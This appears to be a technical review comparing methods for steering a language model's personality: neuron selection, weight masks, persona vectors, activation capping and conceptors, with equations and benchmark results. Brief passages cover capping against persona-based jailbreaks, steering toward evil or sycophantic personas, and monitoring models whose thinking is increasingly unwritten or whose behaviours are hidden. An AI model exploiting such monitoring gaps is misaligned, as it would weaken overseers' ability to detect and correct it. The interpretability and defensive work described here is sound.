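Deng and colleagues measured 0.11 seconds per question for finding neurons with NPTI and 0.26 for fine-tuning with LoRA on the same graphics processor. NPTI is therefore 2.4 times as fast to set up, a much smaller advantage than the "minutes" against "hours to days" that Ye and colleagues claim for their masks. DPN-LE should be far faster than either, because it processes its 2,000 prompts without generating answers. If each prompt takes no more than NPTI's 0.11 seconds per question, the whole search takes less than four minutes.

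Ye and colleagues also say that sparsity makes the model more efficient to run, but they publish no timings, and scattered zeros do little to speed up computation on ordinary hardware. Persona-Pruner removes whole neurons, which makes the matrices smaller. On Llama-3.2-3B, removing a quarter of the MLP neurons cut the number of parameters from 3.21 to 2.68 billion and the arithmetic for processing a prompt by 18 percent. The arithmetic for a whole exchange fell by 38 percent, partly because the pruned model gave shorter answers. Judging by the difference between the two figures, they were about 40 percent shorter.

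Switching personas is easy with a prompt, a list of neurons or an adapter because the model's large matrices stay unchanged. A weight mask requires either a masked copy of the model, which takes another 14 GB of memory for 7 billion weights at two bytes each, or applying the mask during every multiplication, which saves memory but adds computation. Neither is a serious obstacle for one user, but a busy service usually answers many users in a single pass through shared matrices. Adapters and neuron adjustments can differ between users within that pass because each is a small addition. Weight masks give each persona its own version of the large matrices, so the service would have to group users by persona.

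Switching personas mid-conversation creates a further complication because language models save intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new word. Ye and colleagues write that their masks allow switching "without modifying model parameters or caches", but the masks cover the matrices that produce those saved results. After a switch from introvert to extravert, the saved results would still come from the introvert version. The service must either reprocess the conversation or let the two personas mix, and no one has measured how much the mixture affects the answers. Changing an adapter, a set of neurons or the opening prompt raises the same problem.

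Companies offer many models only through a chat window or a programming interface, so outsiders can't apply a mask or push neurons in them. They can write a prompt and, in some cases, pay the company for fine-tuning. The company could use any of these methods, and so could anyone running an open-weight model.

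## Comparison with activation steering

Activation steering adds a vector directly to a model's internal state. Anyone who can adjust the activations of a model's neurons can also do this, and a vector is quicker to make than a mask or a list of neurons. Selecting parts of the model is therefore only worth the extra work if it achieves something that a vector can't.

### Building and adding a steering vector

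The residual stream is the running total that every block of the model reads from and adds to. In LLaMA-3-8B it is a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. To make a steering vector for extraversion, researchers run the model with a prompt that asks for an extravert and again with one that asks for an introvert. They average the residual stream at one layer in each case and subtract:

$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

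Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a careful version of this. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the recipe. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only answers that pass a threshold on both go into the averages. While the model writes, the researchers add the vector at the chosen layer:

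$$h\leftarrow h+c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of the residual stream at that layer, and $c$ sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 50 and $c$ is 0.2, the added vector has a length of 10, regardless of the length of $v$. Researchers can also use persona vectors to detect whether fine-tuning is shifting a model's character and to identify training data likely to shift it.

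Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked steering vectors for four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. They could extract working vectors after 0.22 percent of pretraining, although the one for humour barely worked even at the end. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant. This supports Ye and colleagues' view that a model contains its personas before anyone selects them.

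It is weaker evidence that each persona has one definite location. The earliest vectors still worked, even though their cosine similarity with the final ones was only about 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees. If two directions that far apart can both make a model evil, finding one that works doesn't show that the model itself uses it. Likewise, finding a mask that works doesn't show that the model itself uses that sub-network.

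### The Assistant Axis and activation capping

In January 2026, *The Assistant Axis* applied the method to whole characters. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B give 1,200 answers in each of 275 roles, and averaged the activations for each role. They then found the directions along which the roles differed most. The main direction ran from roles like bard and ghost to roles like reviewer and consultant, and the roles were ordered similarly along it in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The models' default character was almost at the consultant end.

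The axis is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for all the roles. Pushing a model slightly away from the assistant made it more willing to take on other identities. Pushing it harder often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

Activation capping uses the axis only when it is needed. If $u$ is the axis scaled to length 1, then $p=h\cdot u$ measures how assistant-like the current state is. With a lower limit of $\tau$, capping amounts to

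$$h\leftarrow h+\max(0,\ \tau-p)\,u$$

If $\tau$ is 3, a state with $p=5$ stays as it is, and a state with $p=1$ moves 2 units towards the assistant. The researchers report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre answers, including answers to persona-based jailbreaks, without making the models less capable.

Researchers could also use the axis to test whether persona masks work partly by weakening the assistant. They would measure $p$ while Ye and colleagues' masked models answered ordinary questions. If every mask lowered $p$ by a similar amount, whatever the target type, much of the masks' effect would be a general loss of the assistant. Some target traits would probably lower $p$ by themselves, because the study found that "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" are typical of the assistant's end of the axis. Steering a model to be careless or anxious may therefore also weaken its default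 character.

### A pushed neuron is a steering vector

The MLP's last matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, has one column for each neuron. A neuron adds its column to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its column, the MLP adds

$$\sum_i a_i w_i$$

Raising $a_i$ by $\delta$ therefore adds $\delta w_i$ to the stream. Neuron Persona Library relied on this when it added each neuron's column directly.

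DPN-LE raises each selected neuron by $\gamma s_i$, where $s_i$ is the difference between the neuron's average activations on high-trait and low-trait prompts. In each layer it therefore adds

$$v_{\text{DPN}}=\gamma\sum_{i\ \text{selected}} s_i\,w_i$$

Within each layer, DPN-LE adds the same vector at every token, so it is activation steering in twenty layers at once. If it selected all 14,336 neurons in a layer and set $\gamma$ to 1, it would add exactly the difference between that MLP's average outputs on the two kinds of prompt. A persona vector is the sum of such differences over all the earlier blocks, including their attention parts. DPN-LE leaves out attention and keeps only the 0.5 percent of neurons with the largest shifts.

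Seen this way, two design choices look questionable. The method ranks neurons by the size of $s_i$, but a neuron's contribution to the vector also depends on the length of $w_i$, so a small shift in a neuron with a long $w_i$ could matter more than a large shift in one with a short $w_i$. The method also adds the full difference in all twenty layers, although the push in layer 12 already changes the activations in layer 13. With $\gamma$ at 1, the model could end up further towards the trait than any of the prompts moved it, which may be one reason fluency falls so quickly at higher strengths.

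NPTI doesn't add a fixed vector, because the output of $W_{\text{up}}$ rescales its push on each token.

### Why a mask depends on the input

An additive method adds the same vector to every token, while a mask is multiplicative, so its effect depends on the input. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, one for sociability and one for formality, and the MLP has two neurons. Neuron 1 has the column (1, 0), so it adds sociability. Neuron 2 has the column (−1, 2), so it adds formality and reduces sociability.

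To make the model more sociable, we could raise neuron 1 by 0.5 and lower neuron 2 by 0.5, which adds 0.5 × (1, 0) − 0.5 × (−1, 2) = (1, −1) on every token. We could instead use a mask to delete the −1 weight through which neuron 2 reduces sociability.

| | Party question | Tax question | Greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of neurons 1 and 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Output, unchanged | (1, 2) | (−3, 6) | (1, 0) |
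| Output with the push | (2, 1) | (−2, 5) | (2, −1) |
| Output with the mask | (2, 2) | (0, 6) | (1, 0) |
| Sociability added by the push | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sociability added by the mask | +1 | +3 | 0 |

The two methods are equally strong on the party question, but the mask is three times as strong on the tax question because neuron 2 is so active there. Testing only the party question would miss this difference. The mask has no effect on the greeting. If neuron 2 had a negative activation, the mask would make the answer less sociable.

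A mask is still related to steering. If $r_j$ is column $j$ of a matrix with only the deleted weights left in it, then

$$(W\odot M)x=Wx-\sum_j x_j\,r_j$$

A mask thus subtracts one vector for each input channel, in proportion to that channel's activation. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) similarly shows that a simpler edit, to some of the MLP weights of a small Qwen model, is equivalent to pushing the activations in one fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. The edit was made by a program that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote, and it improved the model's maths, partly by stopping it from repeating itself. Many readers had taken this as a new way of programming a network directly. The edit corresponds to a single term of the kind in the sum above, whereas a mask on a matrix with 4,096 inputs can have 4,096 such terms.

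Because a mask has so many terms, it can respond to the context in ways that a single vector can't, but it is much harder to predict or inspect. Its total effect can be very large. The INFJ mask turns the state by 64 degrees at layer 25, and a steering vector at right angles to the state would have to be twice as long as the state to turn it that far.

Some methods multiply activations instead of weights. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, replace the steering vector with a matrix. A vector reduces all the example activations to their average, while a conceptor describes the region they occupy, which has the shape of a stretched ball. In the standard definition, a conceptor multiplies each main direction of that region by

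$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha^{-2}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the average squared activation along that direction and $\alpha$ sets how selective the conceptor is. With $\alpha=1$, a direction with a $\lambda$ of 9 keeps 90 percent of its value, and one with a $\lambda$ of 0.25 keeps 20 percent. This resembles a soft mask, except that it shrinks directions that the examples rarely use instead of deleting single weights.

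### ActAdd and PAS on PersonalityBench

Deng and colleagues compared NPTI with two steering methods on LLaMA-3-8B. One was ActAdd (2023), an early form of the recipe described above. It takes a direction from opposing prompts and adds it to the residual stream at a single layer.

PAS works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each block. It runs the model on items from the IPIP-NEO-300 questionnaire and trains a probe for each head to predict a trait, such as extraversion, from that head's output. It selects the heads whose probes predict the trait well, then uses those probes to shift the heads' output while the model writes. Because a head's output ends up in the residual stream, this is another way of adding a vector there. PAS leaves the model's weights unchanged but requires training the probes.

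| | NPTI | ActAdd | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 8.20 | 6.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.25 | 6.61 | 6.69 |
| Extraversion | 9.86 | 8.84 | 7.57 |
| Neuroticism | 9.92 | 8.90 | 6.98 |
| Openness | 8.50 | 8.52 | 6.93 |
| Average | 9.43 | 8.20 | 6.93 |
| Average variance | 0.49 | 2.10 | 1.71 |

PAS achieved less than a quarter of the possible change from the unsteered score of 6, ActAdd a little over half, and NPTI 86 percent. With about 450 test questions, NPTI's lead over ActAdd is far too large to be chance. ActAdd roughly matched NPTI on openness but had almost no effect on conscientiousness. Its text was also less fluent, scoring 8.87 out of 10 compared with 9.86 for NPTI.

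ActAdd seems to have been less reliable than NPTI from one question to the next, judging by the variances. Each reported variance is the sum of the variances at the two ends of a trait. If the two ends contribute equally, a typical rating was about 1 point from its average with ActAdd and half a point with NPTI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Part of that difference is automatic, because ratings that are nearly all 5s or 1s can't vary much.

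The baselines probably weren't at their best. ActAdd's fluency score of 8.87 would have failed the rule that Deng and colleagues used to choose NPTI's strength, and they describe no similar search for ActAdd or PAS in their main text. Weaker steering might have restored ActAdd's fluency but would probably have lowered its trait score, so it would also have needed a better layer or vector to catch up.

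NPTI also had better data, because its open-ended questions were more like the test than PAS's questionnaire items were. PAS did much better at matching real people's questionnaire answers, so its poor score here may be largely due to the change of task.

The newer vector method *PERSONA* scores higher, which also makes it unlikely that neurons are better than vectors in general. The table shows only that NPTI beat two early methods in one set-up, and a well-made vector now seems at least as good.

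Ye and colleagues don't compare their masks with persona vectors, although they could have built some from their contrasting texts. A useful comparison would make a mask and a vector from the same 128 sentences, test several mask sparsities and vector strengths, and compare trait scores at equal fluency. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether removing 60 percent of the weights achieves anything that adding a vector of 4,096 numbers to the activations doesn't.

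### Choosing neurons by what they write

NPTI and DPN-LE select neurons based on when they fire, without measuring what the neurons add to the residual stream. They could therefore select a neuron that fires whenever the model plays an extravert but only makes exclamation marks more likely.

In the second part of their study, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates a neuron and what it outputs. For each neuron in several open-weight models, they had the passages that activate it most, an automatic description of those passages, and a reading of its output column through a tool called the J-lens. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search then picked the neurons that suited the task, and the researchers used those neurons' output columns as steering vectors. No step required labelled examples or training on the behaviour.

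The J-lens uses the Jacobian, a matrix that estimates how a small change at one layer will alter a later one. As *an exploration of the j lens* explains, the Jacobian gives a local estimate of how adding a given vector would affect later layers. Applying the J-lens to a neuron's column shows which words the neuron makes more likely.

These neurons steered about as well as trained methods, which suggests that single columns are usable directions on their own and gives some support to the idea behind NPTI and DPN-LE. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a column from one layer may still work when added at another.

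The result also suggests that DPN-LE could improve, with little extra computation, by discarding neurons whose columns promote words unrelated to the trait. Running both versions on PersonalityBench would show whether this reduces the damage to maths performance.

A selected neuron needs testing even when its description seems perfect, because the description doesn't guarantee that the choice will work. An experiment on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, used groups of three to five learned features that looked alike. In each group, only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", all three candidates appeared to be about blue, but closer inspection showed that one wasn't specific to blue. The researchers chose the groups to be difficult, so the experiment doesn't show how common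 such lookalikes are.

### Strength, mixtures and monitoring

All these methods are easy to undo. Removing a vector, push or mask immediately restores the original model, though removing a mask requires a saved copy of the original weights. Vectors and DPN-LE's pushes can also be applied in the opposite direction. For example, subtracting the extraversion vector should make the model more introverted. A mask has no opposite, so each end of a trait needs its own mask.

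A steering vector's strength is easy to adjust, but increasing it doesn't always produce more of the same behavior. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on which of four strengths he used. In another experiment, two vectors each steered well for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third one. These vectors were built to behave strangely, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary persona vectors would. Hewitt argues, however, that there is no good reason to consider averages of activations more natural than trained vectors. The Assistant Axis is a milder example that nobody designed. Steering models slightly along it made them play other roles, while steering them strongly often made them mystical.

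The same warning applies to steering with neurons, because DPN-LE shifts activations by a vector in each layer, and combining its neurons for extraversion and openness means adding two vectors together. With any method, traits that will be combined have to be tested together, at the strength they will have in practice.

Persona vectors have a clear advantage over masks for monitoring. The dot product of the model's current activations and a persona vector measures how strongly the persona is present, without changing the answer. With a mask, the closest equivalent would be to run the masked and unmasked models side by side and compare them, which would take twice the compute.

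Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic considers this kind of monitoring more urgent than before because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Reading their answers and written reasoning may therefore miss more. Neurons can also serve as monitors. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. A persona vector is less suited to finding hidden behaviours because someone has to name the persona before building the vector.

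A persona vector is the sensible first choice for a developer who has access to a model's activations and wants to adjust one trait. It needs about a hundred answers for each prompt, takes up 8 KB in LLaMA-3-8B, and can also be used for monitoring. To stop a model from drifting out of character, capping is better than constant steering because it doesn't change normal answers.

Selecting neurons is a better choice than using a steering vector for researchers who want to know what an intervention consists of. A vector is a single object, but researchers can read, test and edit a list of 1,400 neurons one entry at a time. For example, they can remove any neurons that turn out to be needed for arithmetic.

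Masks are harder to recommend for steering than activation vectors. Their main practical advantage is that a masked model is an ordinary weights file, so it runs in software that can't change activations during generation. But a fixed vector can also be stored in the weights file, as an offset (the $b$ in $Wx+b$), if the software allows one. Masks make more sense as a research tool for studying which weights a persona doesn't need.
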